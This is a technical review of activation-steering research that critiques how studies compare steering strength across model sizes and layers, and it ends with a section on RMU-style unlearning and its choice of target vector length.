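To build a steering vector for a concept such as Paris, Wu and colleagues collected a few sentences that name or describe it. They averaged the residual vectors for these sentences at one layer and subtracted the average for neutral sentences. In the uncalibrated version of the experiment, they added this raw difference vector at a fixed layer, with the same coefficient in every model, and measured how much the probability of the concept's first token rose. This increase grew steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to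 14 billion parameters.

Although the coefficient was the same in all five models, the relative strength (the length of the difference vector divided by the residual norm) ranged from 0.12 to 0.27. If the vectors are perpendicular to the residual stream, they rotate it by 6.8 degrees at the low end and 15.1 degrees at the high end.

These unequal strengths make the comparison unsound, but they don't explain the effect's steady rise. The ratio went up and down with no clear dependence on model size, so on its own it should have made the effect go up and down too. Something else in the experiment must have contributed to the rise. Wu and colleagues say in their methods that the residual norm grows with model size, but their measurements on Qwen3 show no steady growth.

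### The corrected experiment

Wu and colleagues then set the length of every added vector to a chosen fraction of the residual norm. They also redefined the effect as the rise in the log-probability of words for the target concept, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", minus the rise for words for a matched control concept, such as Tokyo. A vector that makes all city names more likely therefore scores low.

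They used 24 concepts in five categories: cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions. For each model they tried three layers, at 40, 60 and 80 percent of its depth, and five relative strengths from 0.25 to 4. They chose the best combination of layer and strength using three-quarters of the concepts, scored it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until every concept had been scored. A concept passed if its vector shifted the model towards the target words, the control concept's vector had the opposite effect, and random vectors did neither.

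| Qwen3 model | Pass rate at one fixed layer and strength | Pass rate with layer and strength chosen on other concepts | Average effect with the chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

With the chosen settings, steering worked at every model size. The average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Because the interval includes zero, Wu and colleagues report no significant trend, but they note that a moderate rise is still possible.

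The fixed settings in the table already used relative strength, with Wu and colleagues adding vectors as long as the residual norm two-thirds of the way through each model. The resulting pass rates could easily be mistaken for a collapse in the larger models, so expressing strength relative to the residual norm isn't enough to make models comparable. All five models did best at 80 percent of their depth, but the best strength differed between them. Part of the improvement may also come from the larger set of concepts, since the pass rates at the fixed settings are consistent with an initial set of only eight, where each concept changes the rate by 0.125.

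The best layer may be deeper than any the search tried. The search went only to 80 percent of the model's depth, and in a separate sweep that went to 90 percent, the effect peaked in late layers.

### Units alone do not explain the rise

To find out which choice had produced the apparent rise, Wu and colleagues kept the new measure and the 24 concepts but varied the units (raw or relative to the residual norm) and how the layer and strength were set (fixed or chosen on other concepts). None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. With raw units and fixed settings, the slope was +0.22 per doubling, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62.

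This last combination differs from the uncalibrated experiment mainly in its measure, and that change was enough to make the trend statistically insignificant. The choice of measure therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of units. The trend may still exist, though, because the interval only just includes zero.

Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices (units, measure, or layer and strength) removes the trend. All four combinations use the corrected measure, so they directly support this claim only for the measure. Testing the rest would require correcting the units, or the layer and strength, while still measuring first-token probability.

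The measure may matter because equal changes in a model's scores produce unequal changes in probability. If steering adds 2 to a token's log-odds, a token that started at 1 percent rises about 6 percentage points, to 6.9 percent, while one that started at 20 percent rises 45 points, to 65 percent. A larger model that already gave the target words a higher probability would therefore appear easier to steer even if the vector had the same effect on its scores. First-token probability also has no control concept, so any general shift towards similar words counts as success.

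### How much the flat result rules out

Wu and colleagues calculated their confidence interval by resampling concepts while keeping the same five models. The interval shows how much the slope might change with other concepts, but not with other models. The models differ a great deal, with the average effect falling by 10.3 between 1.7B and 4B. In comparison, a slope of 0.31 amounts to a rise of only 1.4 from 0.6B to 14B.

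An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, about 0.3, but its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −3.7 to +4.3, which includes both a steep rise and a steep fall. The five Qwen3 models also come from separate training runs, as Wu and colleagues point out, so differences in data or training could hide a trend or create one.

The main analysis and the four-way comparison both give a slope of +0.31 for relative units with chosen settings, but the interval in the four-way comparison, −2.87 to +4.05, is about eight times as wide. Wu and colleagues attribute this to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

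Their results for larger models are inconclusive. Qwen3 32B had an average effect of 4.9, and adding it to the regression changes the slope to about −0.7 per doubling. But for models of 24B and above, the search covered only two layers and three strengths, so it may have missed their best settings. In other families, scores fell with size for Llama 3.1, from 11.0 at 8B to 4.5 at 70B, but rose slightly for Gemma 2, from 21.0 at 9B to 22.9 at 27B. All the large models could still be steered, which is good evidence that steering doesn't stop working at that scale.

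### Studies that report a rise

Wu and colleagues say that the steering literature never claimed that steerability emerges with scale, but the statement in *Science*, published six months before their paper, comes close to that claim. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Science* study, explains the method. It finds a unit vector for the concept at each layer and adds these vectors at all layers, multiplied by a coefficient that varies by concept and model. Adjusting the coefficient for each model avoids the main fault of a fixed raw coefficient. However, the claim is about "newer and larger" models, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

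The way researchers extract the steering vector can matter more than any plausible effect of model size. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tests the same 512 concepts on Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier method, which took activations from one fixed token near the end of each prompt, steered 49.3 percent of the concepts. Taking activations at each layer from whichever of the last four tokens attended most to the words introducing the concept raised this to 78.2 percent. When the researchers also used the amount of attention as a graded label for how active the concept was, success reached about 95 percent. An extraction method that happens to suit large models better than small ones could therefore make large models look easier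 to steer than they are.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, within the Pythia family, the average steering effect grew about 3.4-fold from the 160M model to the 6.9B model, from 0.011 to 0.037. The number of steerable concept families levelled off from 2.8B. Pythia models are easier to compare than most because EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order. But the effect is a change in probability, so part of the growth could come from higher starting probabilities in the larger models.

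*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses steering to change which software tool a model calls. Steering worked on every instruction-tuned model with at least 4B parameters and unevenly on smaller ones, but above 4B, larger models were not always easier to steer. On a synthetic list of tools, success ranged from 81 to 100 percent for models of 4B or more and from 27 to 92 percent for the four smaller models. Steering seems to require a minimum level of ability rather than improve steadily with size. A very small model may choose tools too poorly for steering to redirect its choice.

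### The study that found a decline

Ali and colleagues used contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues had tested this method on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The method takes pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end with opposite answers. The steering vector is the average difference between their activations at the answer. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by adding and subtracting the vector with a coefficient of 1, a convention many later studies followed.

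Ali and colleagues extended this to Llama 2 70B for one behaviour, refusing dangerous requests. They tried every layer in each model and took the largest effect. To the three peak values they fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where x is the model's size in billions of parameters and y is the peak effect. The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Almost all of the decline thus occurs between the two smaller models, and a fivefold increase in size from 13B to 70B makes hardly any difference. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through three points, so its fit is no evidence for a scaling law.

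The units of steering strength do not support the conclusion that larger models resist steering more. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the individual differences between paired activations. This is reasonable because it matches the typical distance between refusing and complying in that model, but the vector's length relative to the residual norm can still vary between models. If that ratio was half as large in the 70B model as in the 7B model, the same procedure would have steered the 70B model at half the strength relative to its residual norm.

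They describe adding the vector just before a normalization step to preserve the residual norm. However, Llama 2 is a pre-norm model, so this step normalizes only the copy that the next sublayer receives and does not control the vector's relative strength. They attribute the decline to the additional computation in larger models, which they say drowns out the vector. A lower relative strength would have produced the same results, and they do not report residual norms or effects at other strengths, which could distinguish the two explanations. They suggest scaling up the vector as a next step.

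*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) includes the kind of strength sweep that Ali and colleagues lacked. It varied the coefficient from −10 to 10 in Llama 8B and 70B models, using vectors from the same method. The 70B graph looked like the 8B graph stretched horizontally. The peak effect was the same, and the 70B model's text degraded less at high coefficients. At a coefficient of 1, the 70B model would appear harder to steer, although a higher coefficient steers it as far as the 8B model. The stretching could occur because the vectors are shorter relative to the 70B model's residual norm, or because the model is less sensitive to vectors of the same relative length.

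It may well be true that, with the usual vector and a coefficient of 1, steering refusal had less effect on the 13B and 70B models than on the 7B model, but this narrower finding may not apply to other behaviours. In Panickssery and colleagues' results for the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, in which the model accepts being changed, from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

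### Other ways to be hard to steer

A model can also be hard to steer because no strength gives a useful result. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The author varied the strength and also tested each model on five short Python problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still solving problems, but the largest models became incoherent before they gave it. Searching over strengths is much less sensitive to units than using a fixed coefficient, so this result is better evidence of a real difference between model sizes. But the test is very small, and the author suspects that the result mostly reflects how robustly large models store facts. If so, it may not apply to steering tone or willingness to refuse.

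Some models recover after steering has changed their output. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and looked for answers in which the model remarked on its mistake and started again. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8 percent of cases, and smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models did it less often. Such recoveries would reduce the measured effect of steering on long answers, but they can't affect a test that measures only the probability of the next few words.

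The best layer also depends on what a study measures. Wu and colleagues measured the probability of particular words and got the largest effects at 80 percent of the model's depth. Ali and colleagues measured refusal and found the best layers at about 40 percent. A vector added late in a model may make certain words more likely without much further computation, which is different from changing whether the model agrees to a request. The two studies' conclusions about model size could therefore both be right.

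### What a better test would need

Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts (72 to 96) or models. More concepts would make each model's average more precise but would not reduce real differences between models. If other models vary around the trend as much as the five Qwen3 models do, reliably detecting a slope of 0.3 would take several hundred models over the same range of sizes. About 15 would be enough for a slope of 2, which adds up to a rise of 9 from 0.6B to 14B. It is therefore more practical to test for large trends, preferably in families such as Pythia whose members were trained on the same data.

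Every model would also need an equally thorough search over layers and strengths. The best relative depth can change with size. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* found that the best layer was 15 in the 8B model, about 47 percent of the way through, and 29 in the 70B model, about 36 percent of the way through.

The search also needs a limit on damage to the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues' Paris vector produced a fluent story that mentioned the Eiffel Tower at a relative strength of 0.2, but at 0.35 the model repeated "Parisian" over and over. Most of the strengths in their main search were higher than 0.35, so the settings with the largest effect on word probabilities may be useless for generating text.

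*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives a way to set such a limit. For each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Raj chose the coefficient that changed behaviour most while keeping losses on three capability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions. Of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit, 37.5 percent still changed behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7 percent under the 3-point limit. Applying this procedure to models of different sizes would show how far each can be steered under the same limit on capability loss, even if they need different coefficients.

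## Comparing steering strength across layers

Steering papers often name a best layer. A common way to find it is to build a steering vector at every layer, add each with the same coefficient, and keep the layer with the largest effect. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) uses a version of this procedure. It steers after each layer with coefficients from −1 to +1, picks the layer where the behaviour changes most over that range, and then tunes the strength there. It discards settings at which the model completes fewer than 80 percent of its tasks.

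The same coefficient can give different relative strengths at different layers, because the vector's length and the residual norm both change with depth. A vector of fixed length becomes relatively weaker as the residual norm grows, which makes later layers look harder to steer. Vectors built from differences between activations can also grow with depth, which offsets some or all of this weakening. The apparent best layer may therefore be the one where the model responds most, or just the one where the shared coefficient gives a suitable relative strength.

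### A collapse at layer 24

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered features from sparse autoencoders, using the same set of coefficients at every layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where each direction is a feature. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient between 0.25 and 20 that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points.

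| Model and layer | Features tested | Features that no coefficient could steer | Median coefficient for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 100 | Output collapsed | None given |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at layer 24 to a change of scale. They report a residual norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, and conclude that the same coefficients applied roughly 2.5 times more force at layer 24.

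The paper is unclear about what the coefficient multiplies, but on either reading, the larger norm at layer 24 does not make the intervention relatively stronger. The paper's formula adds the coefficient times the feature's direction, without scaling by the norm. If the direction has length 1, a coefficient of 10 is 13 percent of the norm at layer 22 and 5 percent at layer 24, so steering should have been weaker at layer 24. The discussion of the collapse, however, describes the norm as scaling the force. If the experiment multiplied each coefficient by the norm, the added vector was 2.5 times longer at layer 24, but the residual stream's norm was larger by the same factor, so the relative strength was the same.

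The explanation could still be right if 75 and 188 measure something other than the residual norm. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average norm of 772 at layer 20 of the same model, ten times the figure Khan and colleagues give for layer 22. The two teams may have averaged over different tokens, or the smaller figures may describe a different scale, such as the size of feature activations. If that scale rose faster than the residual norm, the coefficients would have been too strong.

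The collapse is therefore evidence that these coefficients didn't suit layer 24, but it is weak evidence about whether the layer's features can be steered. The study's main finding is that features whose directions have close neighbours in the dictionary needed smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.51 at layer 22 of the 2B model and −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model. This finding is safer because each correlation compares features within one layer, where a change of units multiplies every coefficient by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. The correlation nearly vanished at layer 24, which Khan and colleagues interpret as a depth limit, but the unsuitable coefficients could also explain this. They recommend calibrating the coefficients for each layer in future work.

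### Best layers at equal relative strength

The November 2026 study by Raj reports raw coefficients and relative strengths side by side. Raj first rescaled the vectors for seven behaviours to a common length within each layer, so that a given coefficient adds a vector of the same length for every behaviour in that layer.

Raj still chose layers using raw coefficients. Raj first added and subtracted each vector at every layer with a coefficient of 1, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in a window of nine layers around the layer that worked best. The best layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. The finer search makes the result less dependent on a single coefficient, but Raj did not test layers outside the window at higher strengths.

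In a separate experiment, Raj held relative strength at 0.20 and steered one behaviour at a time at seven depths, from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through each model, measuring the effect on the other six behaviours. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42 percent of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Unequal relative strength cannot explain this peak. In the 32-layer models, 42 percent corresponds to layer 13, which was also the selected layer in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behaviour. This is good evidence that some layers respond more to steering, although the experiment measured only side effects. Repeating the layer scan for the intended behaviours at equal relative strength would be a more direct test.

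Even then, layer 13 may be a good place to read a behaviour, a good place to change it, or both, because Raj took each vector from the layer where it was later added. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, separated the two by taking a single direction from layer 10 of Qwen2.5 7B and adding it at each of layers 6 to 15. The direction distinguishes moral questions that appeal to a rule from those that appeal to consequences. Using questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", Shi measured how much more the direction shifted the model towards that answer on questions about consequences than on questions about rules.

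The gap was between 1.9 and 2.9 on a logarithmic scale at all ten layers, with no clear trend. But the separation between the two kinds of question, measured by a ratio of their distance to their spread, fell from 5.6 at layer 10 to below 1 at layer 15. Layer 15 was therefore a poor place to find the direction, though adding it there worked about as well as at the other layers. This result is limited because Shi added a vector of length 60 at every layer but gives the residual norm only for layer 10, so the relative strengths at the other layers are unknown. The paper also reports conflicting shifts for rule-based questions at layer 10 with the same coefficient, +2.0 in the main results and −1.1 in the layer sweep.

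*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a similar measure of separation, called d′, to choose layers without a full sweep. d′ is the distance between two groups of activations divided by their spread. Multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves it unchanged, so it does not favour layers with small norms. In tests on freely written answers, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 89 percent of the best layer's improvement, using 5 runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers raised this to 100 percent. With vectors built only from prompts, the figures were 80 and 99 percent, and vectors from the last token were the least reliable. These results are compatible with Shi's if separation mainly shows where to obtain a good vector. Experimenters still need to find a suitable strength at the chosen layer.

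### Raw coefficients

Researchers report steering strength in at least four units. A raw coefficient is the easiest to reproduce, since applying it to the same vector at the same site gives the same intervention. It is also adequate for comparing different strengths of one vector at one layer.

Comparing raw steering coefficients across models can be badly misleading. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. It attributes the gap mainly to different conventions for the length of autoencoder directions, but its formula divides each direction by its length before applying the coefficient, so those conventions cancel. Residual norms are a better explanation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average norms of 35 in Llama 3.1 8B and 772 in Gemma 2 2B, a 22-fold difference.

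Even within one layer, steering vectors added with the same coefficient can differ in length. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared a single feature direction with the sum of three, which is 1.91 times as long. At a coefficient of 500, steering with the sum produced philosophical vocabulary in 89 percent of answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, while steering with the single direction produced it in none. When they raised the single direction's coefficient to 1,000, which roughly matches the length of the sum at 500, the vocabulary appeared in 56 percent of answers. At roughly equal length, the sum's rate was therefore about 1.6 times that of the single direction.

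A similar difference in Llama 3.1 8B shrank further when the subtractions were matched in length. With a coefficient of 10, subtracting three directions broke 21 percent of answers to practical requests, and subtracting one direction broke none. At equal length, subtracting the single direction broke 12.5 percent. Each group had only 24 answers, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

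### Fractions of the residual norm

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) argue that steering strength should be relative to the activation's norm, because one fixed length would be negligible at some sites and overwhelming at others. They multiply a unit vector by the norm of the current token's activation and by a fraction between 0 and 1, which they vary in steps of 0.1. They say the fraction means the same thing at every layer and in every model.

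That is right about the size of the disturbance, except that the angle between the vector and the stream also affects how far the stream turns. Equal fractions can still have different effects, as Raj's peak at 42 percent of the depth shows. Xenos and colleagues steered at one fixed layer per model, so their results do not test comparisons between layers.

Relative strength seems to predict damage. Across 56 of Raj's settings, its rank correlation was 0.82 with the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the loss of accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Raj does not give the same correlations for raw coefficients, so it is unclear how much of the predictive power comes from measuring strength in relative terms.

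*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) makes the best-argued case against using the residual norm as the unit. Zhou took the difference between a vision-language model's average activations on frightening and neutral photographs, then added this fear direction while the model judged earthquake damage to buildings. At layers 22 to 24, the average residual norms were 244 to 391, and the difference vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. A vector as long as the residual norm would have been about seven times as long as the difference vector. Zhou expected it to produce broken text, and therefore used the difference vector itself as the unit.

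This is a good reason not to start at a relative strength of 1, but it isn't a reason to reject the unit. Zhou's final setting of half a contrast is about 0.07 of the residual norm at each layer. A researcher who searched relative strengths in steps of 0.1, as Xenos and colleagues did, would have skipped it. This setting raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model identified from 27 to 76 percent, while a random vector of the same length had no significant effect.

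### Multiples of a natural difference

Measuring strength in natural contrasts has the advantage that a strength of 1 corresponds to a change the model undergoes between two kinds of input. Since the contrast comes from the layer being steered, the unit also accounts for some of the growth in the residual stream. From Zhou's figures, the contrast was about 14 percent of the residual norm at the lower end of the range and 15 percent at the upper end.

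Adding a contrast at its natural size can still harm the model's performance. In Zhou's preliminary test, the model sorted photographs into four emotional categories. Adding one full fear contrast reduced its accuracy from 61 to 34 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. Half a contrast was usable for fear and happiness, but for sadness it made the model answer "sadness" almost every time. One reason may be that a difference between averages describes typical inputs, while steering adds it to every input, including those that already lean towards the concept. Zhou also steered at up to three layers, and additions at successive layers accumulate.

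The unit also depends on which examples are averaged. If the differences between them are inconsistent, they partly cancel, so a strength of 1 means a shorter vector. The usual coefficient of 1 in contrastive activation addition has the same problem. Raj's rescaling removes the variation between behaviours within a layer, but not between layers.

### Multiples of a feature's largest activation

For sparse autoencoder features, researchers can also measure steering strength as a multiple of the largest activation a feature reaches on ordinary text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, which made a Claude model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. With this unit, readers can tell whether an experiment stays within the feature's normal range. The unit also accounts for some features being usually weak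 and others usually strong, which a fraction of the residual norm does not.

Measuring steering strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation adjusts for depth where feature activations grow along with the stream. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the magnitude of the top-ranked feature for philosophical language rose from 2.0 at layer 12 to 11.9 at layer 20 and 29.1 at layer 24. However, the maximum depends on how much text the researcher searched, and one unusual passage can change it. Multiples of the maximum also don't directly show how large the added vector is relative to the stream. If a feature with a direction of length 1 has a maximum of 40 and the residual norm is 400, steering at ten times the maximum adds a vector as long as the residual vector itself.

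A steering coefficient can look moderate relative to the residual norm but extreme relative to the feature's usual activation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose coefficients of up to 1,000 for Qwen3-1.7B because the average residual norm at layer 20 was about 1,577. The feature's average activation was 11.9 higher on philosophical answers than on control answers. If the feature's direction has length 1 in the autoencoder, a coefficient of 1,000 is 84 times this difference. It would be a smaller multiple of the feature's maximum activation, which would be higher than its average. Still, the comparison may help explain why they often found repetitive text at these strengths.

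### Which tokens count towards the norm

The average residual norm also depends on which tokens are measured. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1,577 over the tokens of the prompt, including the fixed markers of the chat format, and about 840 over the tokens of the model's answers. A vector of length 1,000 therefore has a relative strength of 0.63 by the first average and 1.19 by the second. If the vector is perpendicular to the residual stream, adding it turns the stream by 32 degrees in the first case and 50 degrees in the second.

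Adding or subtracting a perpendicular vector of relative strength r should multiply the stream's length by √(1 + r²), so the change in length provides a check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the philosophical direction at three strengths and measured the ratio of the stream's new length to its old length.

| Length of added vector | Expected ratio for a norm of 1,577 | Expected ratio for a norm of 840 | Measured ratio |
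|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 1,500 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 2.07 |

All three measurements fit a norm of 840. The researchers attribute this to the lower norm of answer tokens, but they also say the measured ratios are averages over prompt tokens. Both statements could be true if a few prompt tokens have extremely large norms. Suppose 29 tokens have a norm of 840 and one has a norm of 22,950. The average norm is 1,577, but the average ratio for a vector of length 1,000 is 1.15, because the exceptional token contributes only one of the 30 ratios.

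An average norm can therefore understate the relative strength at most tokens. A median is less sensitive to tokens with exceptional norms. Scaling by each token's own norm, as Xenos and colleagues do, avoids the problem. For a vector added only at the last token of a prompt, the relevant norm is the one at that token.

### Does 4-bit quantization lengthen the stream?

The choice of tokens may also explain Shi's puzzling claim that 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, inflates residual norms uniformly. Shi ran three models with 4-bit weights and found an average norm of about 430 at layer 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, compared with the figure of about 50 that Shi gives for 16-bit models. By Shi's account, the steering vector of length 60 had a relative strength of 0.14, equivalent to a vector of length 7 in an unquantized model.

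Little evidence supports this. Shi did not repeat the experiment at full precision, so the comparison between 430 and 50 is not controlled. The quantization method divides weights into small blocks, rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, and converts it back to roughly its original size before use. Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so it is hard to see how it could make the residual stream norm more than eight times larger. Shi's results for Llama 3.1 8B, also at 4 bits, count against it too. A coefficient of 2 gave the same relative strength in that model, which implies a norm of only about 14. If quantization had inflated that norm by the claimed factor, the norm without quantization would be 1.7.

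More likely, a few tokens with very large norms raised the average to 430. The language component of Zhou's model comes from the same Qwen2.5 family and has the same depth and width, and Zhou ran it at 16-bit precision. Its average norms were 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24, where norms are normally larger than at layer 10. A norm of 430 at layer 10 would therefore be surprisingly high for a typical token.

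If the norm at the final prompt token, where Shi added the steering vector, was about 50, the relative strength was 1.2 instead of 0.14, and a perpendicular vector would have turned the stream by 50 degrees instead of 8. Measuring the norm at that token with 4-bit and 16-bit weights would settle the question. Until someone does this, quantization is not a sound reason to discount a large coefficient.

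### What steering papers disclose

To calculate relative strength, a reader needs the coefficient, the vector's length before multiplication, and the residual norm at the tokens where the vector is added. Readers can still calculate it for papers that use raw units if the model and prompts are public. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) defines a vector by a pair of contrasting prompts, a layer and a coefficient. Anyone with the model can run the two prompts to rebuild the vector, then run the prompt being steered to measure the norm.

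Wu and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues, published in 2024 under the name Rimsky, for the convention of reporting raw coefficients without adjusting for the model. Relative strength can't be determined from a coefficient of 1 or 2 in that work alone. It can be computed, however, because the Llama 2 models and the contrasting examples are public, and Raj built new vectors from the same collection of behaviours on the 7B model. Raj's paper gives the relative strength of every selected setting, so readers can compare those settings without running a model.

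Relative strength is harder to calculate for the study of 512 concepts published in *Science* in 2026. Beaglehole and colleagues steer with unit vectors at every layer, so the coefficient gives the length of each addition, but the additions accumulate from layer to layer. After 32 layers, the length of their sum is 32 times the coefficient if they all point the same way, and 5.7 times the coefficient if they are perpendicular to each other. Later layers also respond to the earlier additions. Because no single relative strength describes the intervention, a reader would have to run the model with and without steering and measure how far the residual stream has moved at each layer.

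## Unlearning with a fixed target length, and the first token's large norm

Unlike steering, unlearning changes a model's weights, so that the model can no longer answer questions on a chosen subject, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. One method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to replace its residual vectors on that subject with a fixed vector. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used unlearning methods. The experimenter must choose the length of the fixed vector, and a length that suits one layer can be far too short for another.

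### The RMU loss

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The method needs two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. Before training, the experimenter picks a layer, draws a random vector u of length 1 and chooses a target length c. Write h for the residual vector at that layer in the model being trained, and h₀ for the same vector in the original model. Training minimizes

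L = E_forget ‖h − cu‖² + α E_retain ‖h − h₀‖²,

where E is an average over the texts. The first term pulls the vectors for the forget text towards cu. The second holds the vectors for the retain text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two.

If the first term reaches zero, later layers receive the same vector for any forget text. *Forget What Comes Next* points out that a model asked for the occupations of two people must then give the same answer for both, or no answer.

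### Why a fixed target fails in later layers

Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. They kept c at 6.5, the value from earlier work, and applied the method at each layer from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10 but not from layer 11 on. In the early layers, the residual norm on forget text started below 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, the norm started above 6.5 and stayed where it was, and the loss did not converge. They concluded that c must exceed the residual norm.

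Their theory links a larger c to closer alignment between h and u, which they confirmed at layer 7, but it does not derive this threshold. Geometry helps explain the threshold. Suppose h is perpendicular to u and training moves it halfway to cu. The vector has then turned by 79 degrees if c is five times the length of h, but by only 11 degrees if c is a fifth of that length. Since the next sublayer receives only the direction, a long target disrupts the model well before training reaches it, while a short target has little effect until training is nearly complete.

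A short target is also harder to reach. Huu-Tien and colleagues trained only the chosen layer and the two before it, so everything that earlier layers had written stayed in the stream. The three layers can reach a long target by adding much the same large vector on all forget text, but to reach a short one they must cancel most of an existing vector that differs from token to token. Heimersheim and Turner's argument that overshadowing is easier than cancelling applies here. The residual norm is a sensible lower limit for c, though not a sharp threshold. Raising c much further is undesirable because larger values also reduced the model's general knowledge.

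### Adaptive RMU

Huu-Tien and colleagues propose Adaptive RMU, which replaces c with β‖h₀‖, a multiple of the vector's norm in the original model. They tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5, so the target in those results is five times as long as the original vector at every layer.

At layer 7 of Zephyr, where the fixed target length already worked, the difference between RMU and Adaptive RMU was small. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The original model scored 63.7 percent on biology and 43.5 percent on cybersecurity. RMU reduced both to 28.8, and Adaptive RMU reduced them to 23.7 and 26.5. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 58.1, RMU 56.8 and Adaptive RMU 55.0.

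From layer 11 on, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by an average of 15.6 points more than RMU on biology and 9.6 points more on cybersecurity. This is good evidence that the fixed length caused RMU's weaker results in those layers. But Adaptive RMU also had a 13.1-point advantage on biology at layers 3 to 10, where the fixed length of 6.5 already exceeded the norm, so a length can exceed the norm and still be a poor choice.

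Huu-Tien and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU on three other models. They did not run the fixed target on these models, so the results show where a norm-based target works but not how much it improves on a fixed one. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 |
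| 7 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 |
| 12 | 31.4 / 26.5 / 54.5 | 62.8 / 34.1 / 61.5 | 27.1 / 23.6 / 49.3 |
| 17 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 |
| 22 | 52.0 / 27.4 / 58.3 | 59.3 / 31.7 / 61.7 | 53.4 / 29.8 / 59.4 |
| 27 | 63.2 / 43.7 / 58.6 | 70.0 / 44.4 / 62.0 | 39.0 / 31.4 / 59.4 |
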